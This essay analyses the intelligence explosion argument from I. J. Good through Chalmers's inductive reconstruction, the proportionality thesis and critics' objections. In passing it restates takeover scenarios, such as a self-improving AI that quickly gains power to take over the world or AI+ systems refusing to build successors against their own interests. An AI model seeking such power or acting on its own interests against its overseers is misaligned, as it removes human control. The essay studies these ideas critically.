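# The Intelligence Explosion Argument: Its Structure, Its Evidence and the Charge of Circularity

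## The claim that machines will rapidly outgrow human intelligence

The intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones, and machine intelligence quickly leaves human intelligence far behind. Nearly all writers on the subject start from a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an explosion of intelligence, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers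 how to keep it under control, which people who quote the passage often leave out.

Good's argument here has three steps. He first defines a kind of machine, which leaves open whether anyone will ever build one. He then counts machine design as an intellectual activity, which is hard to dispute. Finally, he infers that if a machine designs machines better than people do, there will be an explosion. Most of the disagreement is over this inference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written in defence of the idea since the 1990s, grants that many people have questioned it.

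In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the inference. If people built the machine, and it designs better than people, then it can design something better than anything people can design, including itself. By similar reasoning, its successor can do the same, and so on. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left this repetition implicit. The repetition matters because Good's definition settles only the first round, which compares a machine with human designers, and only if a better machine is possible at all. Every later round compares one machine with another, and the definition does not establish how large each gain will be, how long each round will take, or whether the gains will continue.

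Good had been more guarded three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine that had no more latent intelligence than a small lizard, then spending far more on one that matched a human baby, and then a little extra on a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an explosion in science at that stage, with progress far faster than ever before. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. The objection that the world itself might slow the machines down also predates Good's famous passage. An editor of the 1962 volume added a note in square brackets saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence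 would need a very long time to make headway.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ mainly in how much more capable it must be. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outperforms the most capable people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Chalmers set a higher threshold, requiring a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

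Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which are in turn better at building successors. Ord uses the term broadly, to include laboratories where people still do almost all the work and those where AI does all of it, systems that edit their own files and those that build new systems from scratch, and gains that keep accelerating and those that die out. In this sense, a company could practise recursive self-improvement for years without an intelligence explosion, which is the special case where the loop drives a rapid rise to superintelligence. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process, and the singularity as the supposed end state.

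The word "singularity" has caused more confusion than the other terms. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky found that people used it for three separate ideas.

One idea is accelerating change, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made popular. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. This idea also involves a feedback loop, since each advance makes the next one easier to design, but human engineers have long been part of that loop. Kurzweil traces the falling price of computation back at least to the 1880s, and his curve shows steady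 exponential growth, with no sudden break when machines take over the designing.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails, "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge thought science fiction writers had already run into this problem, because the harder they extrapolated, the sooner they arrived at something they could not imagine. The strong version of the claim is that nobody can say what a mind much cleverer than their own will do. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

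The remaining idea is Good's feedback loop, which is the one the charge of circularity concerns. Yudkowsky observed that the three ideas support each other in their modest forms and contradict each other in their strong ones. Someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular shrinking of transistors, and with it the growth of computing power) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is making a prediction that Vinge's horizon rules out. They are also assuming that progress will continue at its old pace after much faster minds take charge of it, which Good denied. Evidence for one idea is therefore not automatically evidence for another. For instance, a century of exponential growth in computing does not show whether a machine that designs machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence. Their proponents did not always keep the ideas separate, and Vinge's essay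 contains a version of Good's loop alongside the horizon.

### Thinking better and thinking faster

A speed explosion is also different from an intelligence explosion. Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out the argument for a speed explosion, and quotes a compact version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In that version, engineers double the speed of computers every two years until machines as clever as human engineers take over the work. Two years later, the machines run twice as fast. The next doubling still takes two years of their own time, but only one calendar year, and the ones after that take six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which point the speed has doubled infinitely many times. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, a point where a quantity in a model goes to infinity at a definite date.

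The machines in this story became faster but no more intelligent. Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, so either could happen without the other, though they would work well together if each generation were, say, twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed only "weak superhumanity", and suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand dog-years might never produce one human insight.

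No one prominent in the debate expects real infinities. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics impose limits, but replies that these probably lie far above the human level, which leaves plenty of room for an explosion. Kurzweil said in 2005 that growth rates would stay finite. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) repeats the point and calls "singularity" a metaphor for a change too radical for present-day minds to comprehend. The objection that nothing in nature grows to infinity therefore refutes a feature of certain equations but barely affects Good's claim.

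### From a conversation to a research programme

*John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician, brought the word "singularity" into the subject. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, which looks right. Von Neumann came much closer to Good's idea in his work on automata, which Zhang and colleagues quote. He argued that below a critical level of complexity, a machine that builds other machines can only build simpler ones, while above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. This claim concerns a threshold and does not specify a rate of growth.

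Alan Turing applied such ideas to intelligence before Good did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, records Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and Good's 1959 description of the explosion, which he had not yet named.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated how quickly machines would outgrow human intelligence. His milestones included a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, one with roughly human ability at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and science, one that could match the whole community of computer scientists, and one with many times that community's capacity. He thought the human-level machine would lead to one matching that community in little more than ten years. His equations reached what he called the "infinity point" about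 eleven years after that, which he took as a sign that they would break down before then. He acknowledged that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in several other areas, had not devised good rules of thumb for itself.

Vinge brought the subject to a wider audience with a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in 1993. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between brains and computers, and biological enhancement. If he was wrong, he expected that hardware would stop improving early in the new century because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and the runaway would never start. Kurzweil's 2005 book made "the singularity" a fairly familiar term. Bostrom (2014)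 shifted the question in *Superintelligence* to whether people could shape the first self-improving system, a "seed" AI, so that an explosion would be survivable.

By 2026 companies were trying to put the idea into practice. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and others had shifted strategy over the previous two years and now invest heavily in systems that refine their own prompts, tools, memory and even parameters. Ord reports that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having an AI system design and build its successor, and that they both hope for and fear a radical acceleration as a result. Ord's examples of partial automation start small, with AI finding better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By 2026 they include AI that helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to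 improve them.

Good began with a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, and asked what would follow. The companies are starting with systems that do part of the work of developing AI, so any feedback loop would have to begin before a machine meets Good's definition. The loop would also have more parts than Good mentioned. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip design and the building of chip factories. The software loop would probably come first, because training a new model takes far less time than building a factory.

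### The early dates

Good and several later writers gave dates for their predictions, and the record so far is poor. In 1962 Good guessed 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not", in a sentence that Vinge quotes, that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Chalmers lists that prediction with three others. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021. None occurred, though he had long since marked the article obsolete and dropped both the date and the argument from hardware trends behind it. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and as of December 2026 about four years of his range remain. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by about 2030 and still puts the Singularity itself around 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the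 research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the 2045 date as largely an extrapolation from hardware.

Chalmers distrusted such extrapolations because he thought AI still lacked the right algorithms. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Human-level AI by 2040 looks a good deal more likely now than it did then, so the sceptical forecasts deserve some suspicion too.

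The missed dates are weaker evidence against the argument than they may seem. They were guesses about when the first sufficiently capable machine would appear, whereas Good's inference concerns what happens afterwards. Whether that machine arrives on time does not determine whether an explosion follows. The misses do undermine the practice of predicting the date from hardware trends, along with any confidence in the argument that rested on the dates. The inference itself remains untested because no machine has yet met the condition Good set for it.

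According to critics, the argument needs to show that each improvement will make the next at least as easy, so that the gains compound, but Good and those who followed him simply assume this.

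## The argument set out premise by premise

Chalmers made that assumption explicit in a 2010 paper, which Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits as the first thorough treatment of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. The paper turns Good's paragraph into a list of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Most of the steps are true by definition, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on a single claim about how design ability grows with intelligence.

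### The premises and their qualifiers

In Chalmers's notation, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, by the human-to-mouse standard described earlier. He assumes for now that intelligence is a real quantity by which systems can be compared, and he judges it by behaviour alone. He can therefore set aside the view of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a working copy of a brain might still lack a mind, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

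The argument then runs as follows:

1. The equivalence premise: before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. The extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. The amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. The conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals. These limits are loose, but they still rule out some outcomes. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually carry people to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied in 2012 that scores rising by three points a decade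 add only 90 points in 300 years, which gets people to AI+ at best.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war. Others are motivational, as when governments suppress the research or AI+ systems decide that building a successor is against their interests. Chalmers refuses to define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then amount to "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it", which is close to trivial. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument in New York, understood the qualifier in roughly that way and dismissed it as an escape clause. The paper's definition rules out this reading. If machines stop producing better machines because the design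 problem has become too hard for them, they lack the capacity to continue, so no defeater is involved. In that case one of the premises is false and the argument fails.

Resource shortages are harder to classify. According to a footnote in the paper, they could count as defeaters or not, and the choice will not matter much. But it matters a good deal for forecasting. Suppose that machines know how to design better successors but lack the computing power to build them. If that shortage counts as a defeater, the conclusion remains true even though no explosion takes place. The argument therefore supports a claim about what intelligent systems could do in reasonably favourable conditions.

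Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to stop AI+, the consensus was that it would not, because stopping would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

### From people to AI, and from AI to AI+

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. In one, the emulation argument, he starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, a complex system of law-governed parts. He then argues that people will eventually be able to simulate this machine closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. Several critics deny that any computer could do this. Roger Penrose thinks that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work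 by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be a mechanism on either view, so engineers could build an artificial system that used the same processes. This reply does not work against the view that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one.

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on very few planets, everyone who asks how hard it is to produce lives on one of them, so its evolution on Earth is little evidence of the difficulty. By 2012 Chalmers had given the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested the premise mainly on emulation. He allowed one century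 for simulating cells and their connections, another for whatever internal structure was still missing, and a third for bodies and surroundings. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

The extension premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then people will be able to extend it, and extending it will produce AI+. Both steps follow from the definition. The substantive claim is that an extendible method will produce AI, or that whatever method does so will soon lead to an extendible one.

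Some methods of creating intelligence are clearly not extendible. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observes that doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. This is awkward for Chalmers because emulation is his main support for the equivalence premise. He answers that emulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method, since they could run on faster hardware, work in large groups, or serve as experimental subjects. Machine learning is a much better candidate for an extendible method, and engineers used it to build the capable systems of the 2020s.

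The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted that any of the proposed methods were extendible. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the opening essay of a journal symposium on the paper, reports his argument that hardware breakthroughs come at unpredictable intervals, so nobody can count on the next one. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) records a different objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. As an example of confusing the two, he cited Chalmers's remark that "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". The example is badly chosen, because "we" refers to people, who improve learning algorithms all the time. Walsh's distinction is a stronger objection to the next premise, which requires the machines to do the improving.

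### The induction, line by line

To support the amplification premise, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by mathematical induction, which establishes a statement for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, which may be human, AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ, and one system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. AIₙ creates each later system, AIₙ₊₁, which is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ.

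| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | If AI+ exists, AI₁ exists | Definitional, since AI₁ is just a name for the first AI+ |
| (a) | Each AIₙ is more intelligent than its creator | Definitional |
| (b) | Absent defeaters, AIₙ exercises its capacity to create intelligent systems | Definitional, given the meaning of "defeater" |
| (c) | A system significantly more intelligent than its creator can out-design that creator by a significant margin | Substantive |
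| (ii) | Absent defeaters, each AIₙ leads to an AIₙ₊₁ | Follows from (a), (b) and (c) |
| (iii) | If the sequence never ends, it reaches AI++ | Substantive as first stated, arithmetical after a stipulation about the scale |
| (iv) | If AI+ exists, then absent defeaters there will be AI++ | Follows by induction |

Claim (c) keeps the sequence going. Chalmers drew the reasoning out of Good's passage: because AI₀ was able to create AI₁, an AI₁ that is significantly better at design than AI₀ can create something significantly more intelligent than itself.

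Step (iii) needs repair, because a long series of gains need not add up to superintelligence. Chalmers fixes this by treating δ as a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Any constant percentage gain per generation then eventually reaches that level. It takes seven generations if intelligence doubles each time, 49 if it grows by 10%, and 463 if it grows by 1%.

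The induction also doesn't specify how long each step takes. Chalmers adds "soon after" through a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than a brain and so will complete each step much faster than people completed the first. But each step is a full round of design, construction and testing, and faster thinking shortens only part of it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and considers it a neglected parameter. For 49 generations to fit into three decades, each would have to average a little over seven months.

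### The proportionality thesis

Claim (c) rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

He illustrates how it could fail with a series of shrinking gains. Suppose that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain is

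1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

so intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. The first three generations deliver a gain of 18%, and all the later ones together add about three percentage points. If every generation gains 10% instead, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The two series begin with the same 10% improvement, so a single successful round of self-improvement cannot show which of them is under way.

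Shrinking gains can also raise intelligence without limit but too slowly for an explosion. If the nth generation gains 10% divided by n, the gains run 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, and intelligence eventually passes every level. However, reaching 100 times the starting point takes about 60 billion billion generations. An explosion therefore requires gains to stay large enough over the range of intelligence that matters.

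Chalmers allows the thesis to be restricted to systems of a particular design, provided that people can build one and each such system can build another. He also allows a limit on the number of generations, such as 100, if that many are enough to reach superintelligence. An ultimate ceiling on intelligence is therefore an objection only if it lies fairly close to the human level. Physics seems to leave room above that level, and Chalmers points out that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive near the maximum.

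Chalmers is less confident about two other weak points. One is that more intelligent systems may not be better designers. The other is the choice of scale, because if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. Suppose a system scores 100 and improves by 10% a generation. On a second scale, the base-10 logarithm of the first, it starts at 2 and gains about 0.04 each generation, so its percentage gains shrink from the outset. After a hundred generations, the same system's score has risen 13,800-fold on the first scale and roughly tripled on the second. Chalmers proposes admitting only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence, which makes the argument depend on those judgements.

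Chalmers's positive case for the thesis takes up a single paragraph. He suggests that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. Even among people, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design: Alan Turing designed a computer, and an average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing's machines were far less intelligent than he was, while the thesis concerns designers that create systems more intelligent than themselves, generation after generation. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, concludes that the hypothesis rests on undersupported growth assumptions. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper, the main problem with Chalmers's evidence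 is that it is local, covering some points in time when the argument needs all of them.

Chalmers also considers the worry that designers who proceed by small improvements will get stuck, like a climber on a low hill who can reach a higher one only by first going down. He replies that designs can vary in an enormous number of directions, so dead ends should be rarer than this comparison suggests, and that an intelligent designer can identify promising designs quite different from the current one and move directly to them. Even if returns diminish, he thinks a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

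### Doing without general intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not assume it is. This version requires two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity people care about that rises when G rises far enough. His examples are programming ability for G and a specific kind of reasoning for H.

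G(x) is the level of the capacity in system x, and G′(x) is the highest level in any system that x can create. G is self-amplifying relative to people if it meets two conditions. The first is that G′ exceeds G for people, so they can create a system with more G than they have. The second, which has to hold only among the systems that descend from people, is that a system with δ times as much G as another also has at least δ times as much G′. Suppose people are AI₀ and create AI₁ with δ times their own G. AI₁ then has at least δ times their G′. Since their G′ is at least as high as AI₁'s G, AI₁ can create a system with at least δ times its own G, and the same reasoning applies to each system after it. If H depends on G in the way required, H explodes too.

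Ned Block challenged this part of the argument at a seminar described in Richard Brown's *The Singularity, Again*. He suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that will not explode. On the G and H version, most of the tricks do not need to explode, because one self-amplifying capacity is enough if the others depend on it. Whether they do is a separate factual question, which Chalmers calls substantive and open. For example, programming ability might increase greatly while the ability to settle a war or run a hospital hardly changed. Chalmers expects the link to be stronger if H is something designers can build into other machines. A brilliant designer need not be happy, for instance, but may be good at making happy systems.

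This version also relaxes Good's starting condition. A system well below human level overall could begin the sequence if it were good enough at improving itself or designing successors. Chalmers was not sure such a system was possible. His one theoretical example was the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself, which nobody had implemented. AI companies are now trying to automate their own research, and are in effect betting that such a system is possible.

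The definition of "self-amplifying" still contains the proportionality thesis. The premise that G is self-amplifying therefore includes all the substance of claim (c). The new version makes the thesis easier to state and test but gives no additional reason to believe it.

### The critics and the replies

Besides objecting to the escape clause, Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had never explained what AI, AI+ and AI++ meant, and that introducing an unspecified quantity G to stand for unspecified abilities didn't help. The paper does define the three levels, but only by comparison with people and on a scale it assumes exists. The complaint about G is stronger. G is a placeholder, and until someone identifies a capacity and shows that it amplifies itself, the argument establishes only what would follow if such a capacity existed. Pigliucci also took the whole argument to be an extrapolation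 from the growth of computing power. Brown, who attended the same talk, replied that it rests on evolution and extendible methods and doesn't depend on hardware trends, and the text of the paper supports Brown's reading.

McDermott's main objection was that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions exclude such a series, because every step must be at least δ. McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the argument uses extendibility only in the step from AI to AI+, where a small finite amount is enough. After that step, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

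Both replies are correct about the structure of the argument, but neither gives a reason to think that the steps will stay as large as δ. Chalmers grants that a critic may question this. His fallback is that even if intelligence were close to its limit, greater speed and numbers might do nearly as well as greater intelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years, and places it at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

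The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation. An ordinary computer can never create a system that computes more than a Turing machine can (Turing's idealised model of a computer), so on his view the sequence could never climb from AI to AI++. He added that people already exceed that level, which would put even AI out of reach. Chalmers has four answers:

- Intelligence does not depend on computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and nothing suggests that Einstein is near the top of it.
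- The theorem covers only what a computer can do with its own resources and digital inputs. A machine that could manipulate noncomputational processes in nature, if there are any, might assemble a more powerful machine out of them.
- There is little reason to believe that people exceed the Turing level.
- If they do, some natural process must make it possible, and engineers could use the same process.

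The first answer is enough to defeat the main objection, because Bringsjord's notion of intelligence differs so much from the ordinary one that his result does not apply to the premises.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), a paper in mathematical logic, challenges claim (c) more directly. It ranks machines by the computable ordinals they know, which are numbers that continue counting past infinity. A machine that designs another would presumably know its creation's code and know that the creation asserts only mathematical truths. It could then work out a larger ordinal than any its creation knows, which makes the creation less intelligent by this measure. If that is right, not even one round of the sequence can succeed. But the result depends on the designer knowing that its creation is truthful, and people who train a neural network have no such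 assurance about the network. The paper also leaves open the possibility that several designers working together might escape the limit.

After reading 26 commentaries, Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend. This is slightly unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who, according to Awret, argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander addresses a related question, whether designing a superior mind requires complete knowledge of one's own, and says that emulation, evolution and machine learning could all work without such knowledge.

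The most useful test of the thesis came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. Suppose people taught someone to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The wording follows Good's almost exactly, yet hardly anyone would expect the explosion. Chalmers suggests why: people may not know how to produce a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the pupils' brains may set a limit. A defender of the original argument can reply that a machine designer, unlike a teacher, can replace the brain.

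## Why it seems obvious that a smarter machine would build a smarter one

Many people find the argument obvious for machines, though hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Popular accounts often say only that the machine can program, so it will improve itself, and so it will become superintelligent. A few vivid comparisons make this persuasive. Some of them are real evidence, but usually for a narrower claim than the one people draw from them.

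### What the short versions leave out

In a blog post, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013) described Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI surpasses people in general intelligence, including the ability to build AIs, "so it quickly manages to create an even smarter AI". In this scenario, the process repeats and within weeks or even hours produces an AI that can take over the world. A sceptical post on the economics site Econlib (2013) restated the idea as "someone so smart that he can make himself smarter", and then smarter still, and objected that observation teaches us more about the world than imagination does. Flam (2025), in *AI Thinks It’s Smart. Chimps May Beg to Differ*, reports a shorter version, the common claim that "once these systems surpass us in intelligence, they will quickly enslave us", or else destroy us or solve all our problems.

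All three writers are restating other people's views, so it would be unfair to expect a proof from them. But most people meet the argument in this form, and each version leaves something out. Haggstrom's version includes skill at AI design in its description of the machine, without explaining where that skill came from. The word "quickly" then assumes that the next design problem is not much harder than the last and that each round is short. The Econlib sentence assumes that anyone clever enough to improve himself once is clever enough to do it again. The claim that Flam reports omits self-improvement and goes straight from machines surpassing people to machines deciding people's fate.

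Written out in full, the one-sentence argument needs at least these premises:

1. A machine that programs well is also good at AI research, which includes deciding what to try and working out why it failed.
2. It is good enough to find improvements that its human designers would have missed or reached much later.
3. Each improvement adds enough ability to cope with the next one, which may be harder. This is the proportionality thesis again.
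4. Each round is short, with no long wait for chips, data or experiments.
5. The gains continue until the machine is far beyond any human.

Claims about takeover need a sixth premise, that so intelligent a machine could get more or less whatever it wanted.

The more careful proponents state their premises, as Yudkowsky (2013) does in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His scenario supposes that an AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors, using computing power that it already has or can rent, without building chip factories. It also supposes that the AI can keep reinvesting these gains until it has a huge advantage over people, and can then turn that advantage into power over the physical world. The argument no longer looks obvious once these premises are listed, and Yudkowsky goes on to ask why anyone should believe it.

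### Chimpanzees and people

Chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material with people, and their brains are a quarter to a third the size of human brains. Yet only people have built rockets and walked on the Moon. If such a modest change in the brain made such a large difference, a modest improvement on the human brain might make another large difference.

Yudkowsky puts little weight on brain size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he thinks that if a brain four times larger had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a human, evolution would have produced humans much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in how the brain works. He also argues that improvement did not become steadily harder, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*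 to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified". If blind trial and error could make such progress, designers who understand what they are doing should make it faster.

Robin Hanson explained the gap differently in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which collects the two men's 2008 blog posts and a 2011 live debate. He credits human dominance to culture, which language let people pass on more precisely. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones afterwards. Chimpanzees have some culture, but not enough. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a chimpanzee cannot work as a scientist even in human society. Hanson answered that many people couldn't either, and that there is no reason to think their brains have a different architecture.

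Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, takes this further by pointing out that people have symbolic language and a technology that each generation builds on, while chimpanzees have neither. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences, which can arise only once. Further refinements to physics, for instance, will probably matter less than the original move from no physics to physics. Brains alone also don't easily explain the timing. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, yet human capabilities grew gradually, over thousands of years, as culture accumulated.

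Vinding is right about the timing but goes too far in concluding that nothing comparable can happen again. Language can't be invented a second time, but there may be other such steps, and Yudkowsky suggests that self-modification could be one. People made their gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. A machine might be able to make all the equivalent changes to itself. It would also start with access to the culture that people took so long to build.

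The comparison between chimpanzees and humans shows that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can have enormous consequences, at least when it lets knowledge accumulate. This is a good reply to the claim that minds cannot differ much in power. But it is not evidence for a loop in which each machine builds a smarter one, because chimpanzees did not design humans. Natural selection produced both, and it did not get better at producing brains as brains improved.

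### One scale for every mind

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew intelligence as a single line running from small animals to geniuses and beyond. Vinding quotes a numerical version that gives Einstein 100 points, an average person 98, the "village idiot" 90, chimpanzees 60 and rats 30. On this picture, an AI that improved at a steady pace would pass from the level of the dullest human to that of the cleverest almost at once, and there would be no particular reason for its progress to stop there.

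The best argument for placing all humans so close together in intelligence comes from genetics, and Yudkowsky makes it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Suppose a new mental ability needs ten separate parts, and half the population has each one. Only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal within a species, with only minor differences between individuals.

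Vinding tested the scale against chess, where players have Elo ratings based on their results. A beginner starts at about 300, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would rate around 3600. The gap between beginner and champion is therefore more than three times the gap between champion and best possible machine, whereas Bostrom's picture suggests the reverse. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, and computing power grew about a millionfold in that time.

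Chess is an unusually favourable case for Vinding because a perfect player can do no better than win, while many real tasks have no such limit. Even so, the example shows that two people with the same kind of brain can differ enormously in skill because one of them has spent twenty years practising. Yudkowsky's genetic argument may well be correct about brains and still give little indication of how quickly a machine would cross the human range in any given skill.

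The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, denied that there is a single scale of intelligence. He traced the expectation of superhuman AI to five assumptions that he thought had no evidence behind them: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that it will become general-purpose like the human mind, that silicon can support human intelligence, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He challenged readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth in AI. Kurzweil replied that each further level of ability takes an exponential increase in computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady rate, which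 Kelly considered almost the opposite of an explosion.

The squirrel is a good counterexample to a universal ranking of intelligence, but an intelligence explosion does not require such a ranking. A machine could be better than people at everything that matters for AI research and still be worse than a squirrel at finding buried acorns. Chalmers's version of the argument already allows for this, because it replaces general intelligence with a single self-amplifying capacity. Kelly wrote when the leading AI programs each did one kind of thing, and his expectation that AI would remain a collection of specialized systems now looks wrong.

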